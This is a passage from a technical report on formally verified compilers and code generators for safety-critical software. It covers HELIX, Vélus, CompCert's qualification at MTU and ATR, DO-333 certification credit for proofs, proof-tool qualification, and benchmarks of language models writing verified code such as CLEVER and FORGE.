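| FHCOL | 64-bit floating-point numbers | Number types that a processor has |
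| LLVM IR | 64-bit floating-point numbers | Low-level code for an existing compiler |

The early stages rearrange the formula so that it runs fast, for example by splitting a matrix into blocks that fit the processor's vector instructions. An older code generator called SPIRAL chooses the rearrangements. HELIX repeats each one in Rocq and proves that the new formula is equivalent to the old one, so the result doesn't depend on SPIRAL being correct. This is translation validation, so the proof covers one formula at a time. For the final translation, from FHCOL to LLVM IR, the developers proved the compiler itself correct.

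The step from RHCOL to FHCOL needs a different kind of proof, because the results are no longer equal. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for instance, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3. The proof must therefore show that the error is small enough for the way the application uses the result.

Suppose a robot may keep its speed only if its stopping distance is less than the distance to an obstacle. The program calculates a stopping distance of 1.9995 metres and an obstacle distance of 2.0003 metres, and each result may be wrong by up to 0.001 metres. The exact values could then be 2.0005 and 1.9993 metres, and the robot would hit the obstacle. If the program requires a margin of at least 0.002 metres, it rejects this speed, and for any speed it approves, the exact stopping distance is no greater than the exact distance to the obstacle. If the margin exceeds 0.002 metres, the exact stopping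 distance is strictly less.

HELIX lets users supply a numerical analysis for each application and combine it with the proofs of the other steps. The worked example is the Dynamic Window Monitor, a robot program named after a method of avoiding collisions. The researchers translated it from the original formula to LLVM IR, with a proof in Rocq that includes the numerical analysis. The example shows that such a chain of proofs can be completed for a realistic calculation, but it is weaker evidence about the effort other programs would take, because each may need its own numerical analysis.

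HELIX leaves the translation from LLVM IR to machine code to other projects. For now, a team would have to trust an ordinary LLVM compiler for that step, as users of CopilotVerifier do.

### Compared with a qualified SCADE generator

KCG, the commercial generator for Scade, has no such proof, but it has advantages that matter to a project with a deadline.

| | KCG | Vélus | HELIX |
|---|---|---|---|
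| Input | Scade diagrams | Text in a subset of Scade's language | Mathematical formulas |
| Output | C or Ada | Assembly code | LLVM IR |
| Main evidence | Qualification by testing | Proof for every program it accepts | Proof for each formula, with a proved last step |
| Maintained by | A commercial supplier | Researchers | Researchers |
| Acceptance | Evidence for TQL-1 and ASIL D | Research prototype | Research prototype |

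Missing language features are a practical obstacle for Vélus. According to Patiachvili's slides, each variable must be an integer, a floating-point number or a value from a named list, so it can't be an array. *State Machines in Velus* (Pesin, 2023) lists another verified Lustre compiler that supports arrays but not state machines.

Speed is less of an obstacle. No published test compares Vélus with KCG directly, but both use the same basic method to generate code. In 2023 Bourke, Pesin and Pouzet compared Vélus with Heptagon, an unverified academic compiler that also uses this method, by estimating the worst-case execution time of six programs with state machines on an ARM processor. When CompCert compiled Heptagon's C, the estimates were 24 to 92 per cent higher than for Vélus. When GCC compiled it with light optimisation, the estimates were lower than for Vélus in five of the six programs,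 by up to 69 per cent. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from using CompCert instead of GCC.

Maintenance is a bigger concern. Much of Vélus comes from three doctoral theses, and its installation instructions still name a version of Coq from before it was renamed Rocq. Vélus also includes its own modified copy of CompCert, so a fix in CompCert reaches Vélus users only after someone merges it. The design has been useful to others. *The CoCompiler* (2025) adapts it to turn C back into Lustre. But a company that has to support an aircraft for 30 years would need a supplier to maintain Vélus, or its own Rocq experts.

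Certifiers already know how to assess KCG, whereas the papers on Vélus and HELIX describe no qualification evidence. A team that already uses SCADE can combine qualification with proof by compiling the C from a qualified generator with CompCert, as in the Airbus trial.

### Why Framatome has not adopted Vélus

Framatome, which builds reactor protection systems, already uses CompCert and would gain from a proof that starts at the model. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, its engineers call Vélus "promising" because it would remove the need to generate C and then check it. They object that Vélus does not yet appear to be part of a tool environment that can compile graphical function-block diagrams, which they say nuclear standards require.

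A 2017 trial suggests that the diagrams themselves are not the main difficulty. Bourke and colleagues used Vélus to compile a large industrial program that came from a graphical tool. The program had about 6,000 nodes and 162,000 equations, and compiling it to assembly code took 1 minute 40 seconds. But they first had to remove its lookup tables and replace operators written in C or assembly language with empty nodes, so the trial tested the compiler without producing a working controller.

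The same problem would affect Framatome, whose diagrams mostly connect blocks that it compiles in advance. Vélus programs can now declare external functions, but a proof about the whole diagram would still depend on a correct description of each block. Framatome would also need a translator from its saved diagrams to Lustre, and evidence that the translator is correct. This should be easier to show than for a C generator, because Lustre equations, like the connections in a diagram, have no fixed order. The translator would only have to copy the blocks and connections faithfully, and Vélus would determine the order to run them in.

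## Claiming certification credit for proofs under DO-333

A proof reduces a project's certification work only if the regulator accepts it in place of tests or reviews. In civil aviation, the conditions for this are set by DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C in December 2011. Engineers had used formal methods in avionics long before that, and Military Embedded Systems mentions guidance that John Rushby wrote for the FAA in 1993. But the previous standard, DO-178B, referred to formal methods only briefly as a possible alternative, so each applicant had to justify them from scratch, which is no longer necessary under DO-333. EASA recognises the European edition, ED-216, in the same list as the main standard.

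### What counts as a formal method

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. The model can be a set of requirements, a design, source code or even object code, as long as its notation has an unambiguous, mathematically defined syntax and meaning. The analysis must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property may be false. Brown, Delseny and colleagues explain the reasoning behind these rules in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, published in 2010 on behalf of the subgroup that was drafting DO-333.

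A sound tool may fail to reach an answer or raise a false alarm, but it must never report that a property holds when it doesn't. A tool that finds no violation in the first 50 steps of a run hasn't shown that the output never exceeds 10, because a counter might overflow at step 51. The 101 false "valid" results that Ishii and colleagues got from Simulink Design Verifier are a less obvious example of unsound results. A team could still use that prover on models whose values never reach infinity, but it would have to state this assumption and show that it holds.

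According to Brown's group, an applicant must show that the method's notation is formal, its analysis is sound, and its every assumption is justified. Typical assumptions concern the target computer and the range of the input data. An aircraft project could limit each sensor reading to its real range, as Dantas and colleagues did to remove false alarms, but it would need evidence for the range, such as the specification of the sensor's converter.

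For proofs about requirements, design and source code, DO-333 lists this check on the method with the other objectives for that stage. For proofs about executable object code, the check is objective FM-10 in the next table, which covers the quality of the verification itself. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains this in answer to a question from industry about why the object code table has no such entry. FM-10 applies whenever a team uses formal methods to verify the executable against its high-level or low-level requirements, so proofs at that level don't get easier treatment. The objectives for the executable stay the same whether a team tests or proves.

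FM-10 requires the applicant to show that the method is correctly defined, justified and appropriate. For a proof about machine instructions, this includes showing that the formal definition of each instruction matches the real processor. Such a definition can be wrong without causing any proof to fail, as happened with CompCert's incomplete register lists. The Forum, a user group of the two bodies that publish the standards, offers its paper as information, not official guidance.

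### What people and tests still have to do

DO-178C already allows teams to verify requirements, designs and source code by review or analysis. A formal analysis is one kind of analysis, so these objectives needed no change. Proof is the better method for some of them because it can establish requirements that contain "always" or "never", which a finite set of tests generally cannot.

People still have to compare the formal statement with the requirement as written in words. The formal version must be conservative, meaning that if it holds, the original requirement holds too. Suppose the requirement says that an actuator command *c* shall stay within 10 degrees of neutral. The formula *c* ≤ 10 isn't conservative, because it allows −40. The formula −9 ≤ *c* ≤ 9 is conservative, though stricter than necessary. People must also review each derived requirement, meaning one the designers added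 themselves, because no proof can show that there was a good reason to add it.

Proof can replace tests of some properties of the executable. Worst-case execution time and stack use are the usual examples, and a team can also prove that the code meets its functional requirements. But Brown and colleagues write that testing remains mandatory and will stay the main way to verify the executable. For example, an integration test on the hardware can show that the program receives the right signal from the right pin, but a proof about the code can't.

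### Four activities in place of structural coverage

Structural coverage, such as MC/DC, shows what a set of tests has missed, but it cannot assess a proof, which considers every input. Even when a team has proved every listed requirement, the list can be incomplete and the code can do things that no requirement calls for. DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot (2013) and their co-authors from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA describe in *Testing or Formal Verification*.

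The thrust reverser from the discussion of MC/DC shows what each activity contributes. Its code is:

`if (ground && (lever || service)) open_reverser();`

Suppose the code has two low-level requirements. On the ground, a lever or service command must open the reverser (R1). In flight, the reverser must stay shut (R2).

*Complete coverage of each requirement* means that the team has proved R1 and R2 for all inputs and justified the assumptions. Trying to prove R2 catches the error that full MC/DC missed. If the code generator leaves out the inner brackets and writes `ground && lever || service`, a service command opens the reverser in flight, so the proof fails. The assumptions need as much care as the proof, because R2 refers to the variable `ground` and protects the aircraft only if that variable is false whenever the aircraft is flying.

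*Completeness of the requirements* means the team has specified an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. The three inputs have eight combinations, of which R1 covers three and R2 covers four. Neither covers an aircraft on the ground with no command, so code that opened the reverser by itself at touchdown would satisfy both. The team needs a third requirement, R3, that the reverser stay shut in this case. A tool can check that the cases cover all inputs and don't overlap, and a simple search can find a case that omits an output. Neither method can reveal a function that nobody thought of, such as a cockpit warning when the reverser opens. In the 2010 draft, a team that could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage.

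*Unintended dataflow* concerns side effects. The proofs of R1, R2 and R3 cover only the reverser command, so they would still succeed if the function also wrote to a variable used by the brakes. The team therefore compares the variables the code reads and writes with those the design allows. SPARK and Frama-C both have notations for this comparison, and tools can perform it automatically.

*Extraneous code* is code that no requirement calls for, including code that can never run. Under DO-333, teams look for it by review or by an analysis "other than formal". Moy and Ledinot attribute this to computability theory, which shows that no tool can decide for every program whether a given line can run. A sound analyser therefore overestimates what a program can do. This is safe when checking whether an overflow could happen, but unsafe when searching for dead code, because the analyser may treat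 a dead line as reachable and fail to report it. The earlier activities make the review smaller, since the team has already proved what all reachable code does.

It is less clear what a team must do if it combines proofs with tests. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, states that if a team uses any testing to show that the executable complies with its requirements, it must measure structural coverage in the conventional way. Read literally, this would leave little use for the four activities, because the slides also state that some testing is always necessary. Airbus proves low-level requirements, applies the four activities to those proofs, and tests high-level requirements. A team that wants to divide the work differently should agree this with its regulator before it drops any coverage measurements.

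### Carrying a source-level proof to the object code

Tests of the executable also check the compiler, so replacing them with a proof about the C code removes that check. DO-333 therefore requires the applicant to verify property preservation between source and object code, an objective that DO-178C does not have. Without evidence of preservation, the proof can replace work on the source code, such as a review, but the applicant cannot claim credit for the executable.

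Teams usually rely on traceability. Moy and Ledinot recommend coding rules that exclude hard-to-trace constructs, compiler options that preserve the control flow of the source, and traceability analyses from the compiler's supplier. Level A projects already do much of this work to find instructions that the compiler added, so the extra effort is moderate. This evidence is weaker than a proof, because an instruction can trace perfectly to its source line and still add the wrong register. The argument is most convincing when the compiler uses a few fixed patterns that engineers can examine one by one, which normally requires switching optimisation off.

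The project still runs integration tests on the target hardware, and these may expose a compiler error in a proved function. But the tests are based on the high-level requirements, so they may never include the unusual input that triggers the error. They are therefore better used to support a traceability argument than to replace one.

A team can also avoid the question by proving the property on the object code. Brown and colleagues allow this if the analysis gives each instruction the same meaning as the hardware does. The British company D-RisQ has a tool called FEVER for proof at this level, and Airbus already analyses executables directly to calculate execution time and stack use. In 2013, however, Moy and Ledinot considered proof of many functional and dataflow properties feasible only on source code. Part of the reason still applies, because compiled code has lost most of the types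 and variable names that engineers use to state such properties.

The last option is a compiler with a proof of semantic preservation, such as CompCert. Its theorem covers every property of a program's observable behaviour and remains valid with optimisation on. To claim certification credit for the theorem, the project must also qualify the compiler under DO-330, because it would be using the compiler to eliminate work on the object code. Few projects attempt this because of the effort.

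### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus has the longest record of replacing tests with proofs. A group there began moving formal methods from research into its development teams in 2001. Wiels, Delmas and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) that the company obtained certification credit for them on the A380. DO-178B was then in force, so Airbus had to agree the method with the authorities as an alternative. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus has also used the method, called unit proof, on parts of the critical software for the A350 and the A400M military transport.

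Unit proof replaces unit testing, in which engineers test each C function separately. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as formal contracts. Each contract states which inputs each output may depend on and what must hold before and after the function runs. A programmer then writes the function in C. A proof tool extracts the data and control flow from the C code, and the engineer compares them with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the function meets its contract, and the engineer examines whatever it fails to prove.

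For the reverser, the contract would list `ground`, `lever` and `service` as the only inputs and state R1, R2 and R3 as postconditions. An engineer who later changed the function would run the proof again, whereas unit tests might need new cases and new expected results. Airbus reports that, even with the additional activities that proof requires, unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it simplifies maintenance.

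Engineers analyze the object code, including the effects of the compiler's options, to show that the compiler preserves the proved properties. They also check by hand that each contract specifies an accurate value for every output under every condition, and an independent reviewer searches the source for unreachable code. High-level requirements remain in ordinary language, and Airbus verifies them with integration tests, which also cover timing and hardware.

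Airbus gives no hours or defect counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the saving is. The account also comes from people with a stake in the method. Moy and Ledinot's co-authors Hervé Delseny of Airbus and Virginie Wiels of ONERA worked on the supplement, and Yannick Moy works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools. Still, Airbus has used unit proof on several aircraft over many years, so it probably costs no more than the tests it replaced.

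### Robustness proofs at Dassault and a demonstration for NASA

Dassault Aviation has instead used proof to show that its flight control software withstands abnormal inputs. Its Falcon business jets run C code generated from a graphical model of dataflow and state diagrams. The engineers attach a few hundred assertions to the model, mostly limits on the arguments of library functions, and the generator carries them into the C. The units they analyse average about 50,000 lines of code.

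The engineers then use two Frama-C plug-ins to prove the assertions. The first, value analysis, uses abstract interpretation to calculate the range of each variable from the ranges of the inputs, taking floating-point rounding into account. It proves about 85 per cent of the assertions and also checks for overflow and other run-time errors. The engineers prove the remaining assertions with the second plug-in, WP, and automatic theorem provers.

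These proofs show that a model-level property still holds in the generated C code, because each assertion starts in the model and the tools check it on that code. They don't show how much proof saves compared with testing. Dassault had judged that designing tests for broken internal assertions was costly and inconclusive, so its engineers had justified the assertions by manual analysis. The proofs strengthened that analysis, and the company described their use as experimental.

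NASA commissioned examples in 2012 for companies without such experience. *DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, then at Rockwell Collins, applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system in three separate studies. It focuses on the evidence that each method could supply for the verification objectives of DO-178C. Cofer and Miller did not intend it as a complete certification effort, so it can show applicants what to submit but not what an authority will accept.

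AdaCore's tools support a similar approach for SPARK programs. The company's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes a project that writes its low-level requirements as SPARK contracts, proves them, and claims credit for reduced testing under DO-333.

### CompCert in a nuclear plant's emergency generators

CompCert's first safety qualification was in nuclear power, for the software of a digital controller that starts, stops and regulates MTU's diesel engines. These engines drive emergency generators of up to 7 megawatts, which may have to power a reactor's cooling systems if the grid fails. The qualification was under IEC 60880, the standard for software that performs the most important safety functions in a nuclear plant. The controller's software also complies with the general safety standard IEC 61508, according to a 2018 paper by Kästner and colleagues, who include engineers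 from MTU and AbsInt.

Kästner and colleagues also explain why MTU changed compilers. The old compiler had a long record of use, but new bugs still appeared from time to time. MTU had to assess each one and sometimes change its code and review checklists. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU had two options, both expensive. It could pay the supplier to check whether bugs found in later versions also affected the old one, or it could qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite.

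MTU accepts a critical tool on three grounds: a structured development process, good experience in use, and validation. The proof was strong evidence for only part of the toolchain, so the company divided the path from C to executable into stages and found suitable evidence for each:

| Stage | Tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | GCC | A test suite tailored to the few constructs that MTU's coding rules allow |
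| Compilation | CompCert | The machine-checked proof, plus a public test suite because the proof does not cover all of the parser |
| Assembly and linking | GCC | A comparison of each executable with CompCert's output, made by the tool Valex |

Valex is a translation validation tool that AbsInt supplies with CompCert. It disassembles the finished executable and checks that every compiled function is there, with instructions that match CompCert's internal version of the assembly code. It also checks that variables have the right sizes and initial values and are in the right sections of memory. Because it uses the internal version rather than the printed assembly text, it should also catch printing errors like the swapped operands that Monniaux and Boulmé describe. In 2018 it worked only for PowerPC processors and two sets of assemblers and linkers.

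MTU used the static analyser Astrée to show that the source had no undefined behaviour. A related tool checked more than 85 per cent of the coding rules, and the rest, such as choosing understandable names, needed human judgement. Replacing the compiler therefore meant qualifying three tools, including Astrée and Valex.

Adapting the software itself took little work. MTU already wrote in a restricted subset of C, and only one source change was related to that subset. CompCert didn't accept the old compiler's marker for functions that respond to interrupts, so the engineers used assembly language to write the code that saves the processor's state. They also adjusted the build process and the linker's control file.

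In return, MTU could turn on optimisation, which it had kept off with the old compiler to ensure traceability and reduce risk. Static analysis gave these changes in the upper limits:

| Part of the controller | Worst-case execution time | Worst-case stack use |
|---|---|---|
| Main synchronous function | −41% | −50% |
| Interrupts | −19% to −22%, depending on the mode | −18% |
| Total | −28% | −39% |

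As in the Airbus trial, this comparison is between optimised and unoptimised code, so it measures the value of being allowed to optimise. MTU still ran all its functional tests despite the qualification, first in a simulated environment and then on a real engine, and they revealed no compiler errors. The paper argues that the proof can reduce testing but gives no figure for a reduction at MTU.

### The first credit for a compiler in avionics

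In 2011, when Airbus was studying CompCert for flight control software at the strictest level, Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues published an evaluation that discussed the certification issues. CompCert was first qualified in avionics at the beginning of 2026, when it was accepted for the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional turboprops. In the July keynote *Building trust*, Blazy (2026) described this as the step from research prototype to production tool.

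AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) states that, for the first time, a project could claim credit for using a compiler for critical avionics software, under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 together. The credit is for preserving properties between source and object code, even with optimisation. A team that has proved low-level requirements on the C code can then use those proofs in place of some tests of the object code. AbsInt mentions tests that the executable complies with its low-level requirements and tests that it is robust against abnormal inputs.

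A team can claim this credit only if it has proved properties of its source code, so changing compilers is not enough to let it drop these tests. The team must still run integration tests on the hardware. The announcement describes what the qualification permits, but not how many tests the ATR project dropped.

AbsInt describes its qualification kit as suitable for the highest assurance levels, but it has not published this computer's DAL or CompCert's tool qualification level. Because a compiler could insert an error into the program, DO-330 would normally require TQL-1 for level A software and TQL-2 for level B, unless the authority accepted an alternative argument.

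There are also no figures for the work involved. CompCert's project page describes it as "a huge effort" by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus. The proof had existed for years, so most of the effort must have gone into requirements, tests, documents and evidence for the unproved parts, in the form that DO-330 requires. A company considering the same step would need to know how much of this work it could reuse. AbsInt sells the kit for that purpose, but each project still has to qualify the tool for its own use, and no second avionics project has yet shown how much work that takes.

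### Who checks the proof tool?

If a team drops tests because an analyser or model checker has proved a property, that tool needs qualification too. Qualification is distinct from FM-10 because soundness is a mathematical claim about the method, and a tool can implement a sound method incorrectly. The team therefore needs separate arguments that the method is sound and that the tool implements it correctly.

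The second argument can be surprisingly light. A proof tool can only miss errors, so it needs TQL-5 or at most TQL-4. *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools*, a 2015 presentation, describes how researchers imagine a much higher requirement. It discusses how to keep the high assurance of formal tools without raising the requirement, which would discourage their use. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* compares the demands of several standards, also to show researchers that qualification might not be so hard.

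*Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* is much less optimistic. Many proof tools depend on SMT solvers, and the major solvers have between 100,000 and 250,000 lines of highly optimised C or C++. Users still find bugs in mature solvers. The presentation concludes that the traditional qualification process is infeasible for SMT solvers. Both views can be right, because a user can test a solver well enough to satisfy TQL-5, but those tests give limited assurance about the next formula, which may be unlike anything in the test suite. When a proof replaces tests of flight software, an assessor may want more evidence than TQL-5 requires.

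In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a study for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated a way around the problem using Kind 2, an open-source model checker for Lustre. In one case study, they prepared a conventional qualification package for the whole tool. In another, they had Kind 2 produce a certificate with each result and examined whether a project could qualify only the program that checks the certificates.

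Take a Lustre model that smooths a signal. It stores a value that starts at 0. At each step it clips the input to at most 10, replaces the stored value with the average of itself and the clipped input, and outputs the result. To prove that the output never exceeds 10, the model checker has to find an invariant, such as "the stored value is at most 10". Finding one can require a long search with complex software. Checking it takes three short arguments:

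- The starting value, 0, is at most 10.
- If the stored value and the clipped input are both at most 10, so is their average.
- The output equals the new stored value, so it is at most 10 too.

The certificate contains the invariant and a detailed proof of these steps. If a bug in the model checker or its solver produced a wrong invariant, at least one step would fail, and the checker would reject the certificate. This is the same division of labour as in Necula and Lee's packet filters. The checker can miss an error just as the model checker could, so it needs the same qualification level. But the checker is far smaller and simpler than the model checker, and the project can upgrade the model checker or the solver without repeating the qualification.

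The method adds work to every proof, because the tools must produce and check a certificate for each property. If Kind 2 mistranslates the Lustre program, it can produce a valid certificate for the wrong model, so a project needs separate evidence that this first translation is correct. Because the certificate is about the model, a project can use it to claim credit only for verifying the design.

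Teams that can't qualify a tool in the normal way have another option under DO-330, which mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method. These are two independently developed tools that do the same job. Two model checkers with different solvers might count as dissimilar. But Pothon reports that the Forum for Aeronautical Software could not agree on a paper about this option and withdrew it, so an applicant would have to develop the rationale alone.

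### Why few projects claim the credit

Lack of recognition was no longer an obstacle once DO-333 appeared, but uptake has been slow, partly because developers lack knowledge. Cofer, Klein and colleagues (2015) note in *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools (Dagstuhl Seminar 15182)* that most avionics developers don't know which formal tools suit which problems, and that the tools demand different levels of expertise. Even a successful tool can take a lot of an engineer's time. When Wiels and colleagues applied model checking to SCADE models with Airbus, people spent so long trying to understand the counterexamples that ONERA built another tool to extract the relevant parts.

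There were also few precedents. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that such tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA, encouraged by the FAA, commissioned a study of whether it was feasible. Without a precedent, even an applicant with a good proof risks having the authority reject the argument late in the project. The team would then have to write and run all the tests it had hoped to avoid.

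The main obstacle is that the costs come first and the savings are partial, which training and precedents would not change. A team has to write formal requirements, justify its method and assumptions, qualify its tools, carry out the four activities and show property preservation, and it still needs integration tests. A company that certifies one product and seldom changes it may never recover the expense. Airbus could recover it because it maintains similar software for decades and repeats the proofs with every version.

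The possible savings are large enough to justify the attempt for some companies. Wiels and colleagues put verification at more than half the cost of developing critical software, and Moy and Ledinot write that some projects spend up to seven times as much on it as on all other development work. Proof is harder to justify on safety grounds. According to Moy and Ledinot, no fatal accident between the introduction of DO-178B in 1992 and their article in 2013 was attributed to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. A manager can reasonably conclude that the existing tests work, even if they are expensive.

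The ATR qualification mainly helps teams that already prove properties of their C code. They previously had to give up optimisation to keep the object code simple enough to trace. With a qualified CompCert, they can use their proofs for the executable and also get faster code. A team that relies only on tests would first have to meet all the other requirements of DO-333.

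## Code written by language models and code compiled from neural networks

Code generators and compilers such as QGen, CompCert and Vélus follow fixed rules, so engineers can test them, qualify them or prove them correct. A language model also turns a description into source code, but it has no defined translation to prove correct and may produce a different program each time it is given the same description. Its past programs are weak evidence about the next one, so engineers have to check each program separately.

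Neural networks that run on board as part of the control software pose a different problem. Turning a trained network into C is mechanical, but a property that holds for the network over real numbers can fail in the floating-point code that the aircraft or car runs.

### Specification, program, proof and checker

In *P3*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) define verified code generation as a task that starts from a formal specification, which has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition relating inputs to outputs. The language model writes a program and a certificate. An independent checker accepts them only if the certificate establishes that, for every input satisfying the precondition, the program ends and returns an output satisfying the postcondition. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the certificate is a complete proof. In Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications,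 it consists of annotations, such as loop invariants, that a solver uses to finish the proof.

One example is a function that returns the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list isn't empty, and the postcondition is that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger. The language model writes the function and a proof, and Lean checks each step of the proof. If a step fails, Lean reports the goal it couldn't prove, and the language model revises the proof or the function and tries again. As with proof-carrying code, the producer doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof is checked.

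How the language model writes the function affects how hard the proof is. One version compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof follows the same structure, showing that if the postcondition holds for the rest of the list, it holds for the whole list. Another version goes through the list and keeps a running maximum. That code is shorter, but its proof needs an extra statement, not found in the specification, about a running maximum with an arbitrary starting value. Li and colleagues therefore have the language model plan the program and the proof together before writing either. In tests with four language models on three benchmarks, this raised the share of tasks solved by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two simpler methods. On the harder tasks, it also cut the cost of using the language models by up to about 40 per cent.

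Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, survey systems that use the same loop for C programs. A language model proposes a bug repair or a loop invariant, and the model checker ESBMC checks it. One of the three researchers is ESBMC's lead developer, so the survey is better evidence that such systems exist than of how well they work.

### From one task in 161 to more than fifty

CLEVER, a benchmark in Lean, tests every step from an English description to a proved program. Each of its 161 tasks describes one small function in English and includes a human-written reference specification. The system under test writes its own specification from the English description and proves it equivalent to the reference. It also writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed all of these steps for more than one task.

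Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with three newer systems and audited the benchmark itself.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs proved against the reference specification | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| Of these, programs for which the system's own specification was also accepted | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| Programs proved on the 78 tasks with a sound reference | 70 | 72 | 53 |
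| Programs proved against a flawed reference | 34 | 33 | 24 |

Claude's result rose from 55 to 59 in an extra run that let it propose several specifications for a task. The original evaluation used older language models, different tools and a 600-second limit, so better language models may explain only part of the improvement.

For functions of this size, writing the proof is no longer the main difficulty. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. In another 13 tasks, the English could reasonably be read differently from the reference. Faults in other fixed parts of the benchmark made four tasks infeasible, two of them because they depended on open mathematical conjectures.

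### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The last row of the table matters most for safety. The proofs in that row are valid and Lean accepted them, but each establishes something other than what the English description specified.

Suppose someone specifies a function that finds the largest number in a list but forgets to require that the result be in the list. A function that ignores minus signs and adds up all the numbers would then pass, because no number in the list can exceed that total. For 3, 8 and 5 it returns 16 instead of 8, and a better proof checker would not catch the error, because the proof that the function meets its specification is correct.

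Other errors make a specification too strong. In 15 of CLEVER's tasks, the specification used "and" where it needed "if". "If the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" allows any result for an empty list. "The list is not empty and the result is its largest number" is false for an empty list, whatever the function returns, so no program can satisfy it if the function has to accept empty lists. The engineer learns of the error when the proof fails. A specification that is too weak gives no such warning, and Sosso and colleagues report that attempts to prove programs exposed only about half of the flawed references.

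Comparing two specifications written by different authors exposed most of the flaws, but this check can mislead because two specifications that no program can satisfy are logically equivalent. CLEVER's scoring accepted two such pairs. Specifications can also differ because the English is ambiguous. When Claude listed the reasonable readings of 105 tasks, only 15 of its 290 specifications matched the reference. The differences most often concerned inputs at the edge of the permitted range. A requirement for a limiter would be ambiguous in a similar way if it didn't say what to output when the sensor fails.

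In C, a contract can also be too weak in what it says about memory. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, give the example of a function that adds the first two numbers in a buffer and stores the sum at an address chosen by the caller. In simplified form, its main lines are:

`*eaten = buf[0];`

`*eaten = *eaten + buf[1];`

A tool based on a language model wrote a contract for this function, and Frama-C proved that the function meets it. But the contract allows the caller to store the sum in `buf[1]`. If the caller does this with a buffer holding 3 and 5, the first line overwrites the 5 with 3, and the second computes 3 + 3 = 6 instead of 8. The contract must also require the destination to lie outside the buffer. Zhou and colleagues work out such conditions by analysing the code and don't let the language model weaken them. On 84 functions from real systems, their method got the memory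 conditions right for 93 per cent, compared with about a third for the best earlier tool.

Teams can test a specification before they rely on it. Li and colleagues built a benchmark from existing software libraries and checked that each specification was consistent with the original library's behaviour and rejected deliberately altered versions. They also had a language model flag trivial specifications. People still have to compare the formal specification with the requirement, as DO-333 expects.

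A team that already has a design model can avoid much of this risk by using it as the specification. Translation validation works regardless of how the code was written, so a language model could write the C code for a limiter, and a checker could compare the code's outputs with the design model's for every input. The design model might still be wrong, but the team has to review it anyway.

### From generated Java back to a model

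Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with model-driven engineering in a system named FORGE, which works in the opposite direction from a code generator. A language model writes a controller in a restricted subset of Java, and FORGE extracts formal models from the code for three proof tools:

| Tool | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Dafny | Each transition between modes meets its contract |
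| FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | The controller never deadlocks or gets stuck in an endless series of internal events |
| Isabelle, a proof assistant | Every mode has a possible next step, and the invariants hold |

FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the language model's next attempt.

The researchers tested FORGE on a ground robot, a collision-avoidance controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. The Java programs had 221 to 618 lines. All 15 runs with feedback passed all three tools after two or three attempts, while none of the 30 programs written without feedback passed. In another 15 runs, the language model received errors from compilation and extraction but not from the proof tools, and every final program failed at least one proof tool.

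The tools found different errors. In one version of the gas robot, the final mode contained no code. Dafny had no contract to check there, and FDR4 accepted the mode, but Isabelle's proof failed because the mode had no next step. The researchers also found that their original templates produced some proof goals that were simply "true", which any program satisfies. They rewrote the templates and added an audit that rejects such goals.

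FORGE doesn't prove that the extracted models mean the same as the Java. If the script that extracts the state machine, which has about 4,400 lines, gave two transitions the wrong priority, FDR4 and Isabelle would both check a state machine that the Java doesn't implement. Regression tests confirm that the extraction gives identical results each time, but those results could still be wrong. The researchers leave tool qualification to future work and describe FORGE's output as evidence for an engineer to review. Because the proofs are about models of the source code, a project would also need a reason to trust the Java compiler and every step after it.

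### What cheap proofs change about the cost of verified tools

Language models weaken two objections to proving a compiler or code generator correct: the effort of the first proof and the need to redo it after revisions. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) developed a theory of rounding errors and its Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, and relied on Rocq to check the individual steps. A coding agent also generated the experimental compiler Axon. If an agent can write such proofs, it can probably repair many of them after a revision.

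Someone still has to define the source and target languages exactly, and Simulink does not yet have a complete definition. Someone also has to read the theorem and confirm that it states the intended property, which the CLEVER audit shows is easy to get wrong. The proof also has to cover the program that runs. Murray's proofs cover the theory, but a separate, unverified Python program applies it.

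Qualification costs also remain, as they did for CompCert on the ATR computer, so cheaper proofs weaken the case against building a verified tool more than the case against qualifying one. Cheaper proofs could matter most for a language with a formal definition, such as Scade. Li and colleagues measured the saving on tasks much smaller than a code generator, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a full generator.

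### A proof over real numbers, a program in floating point

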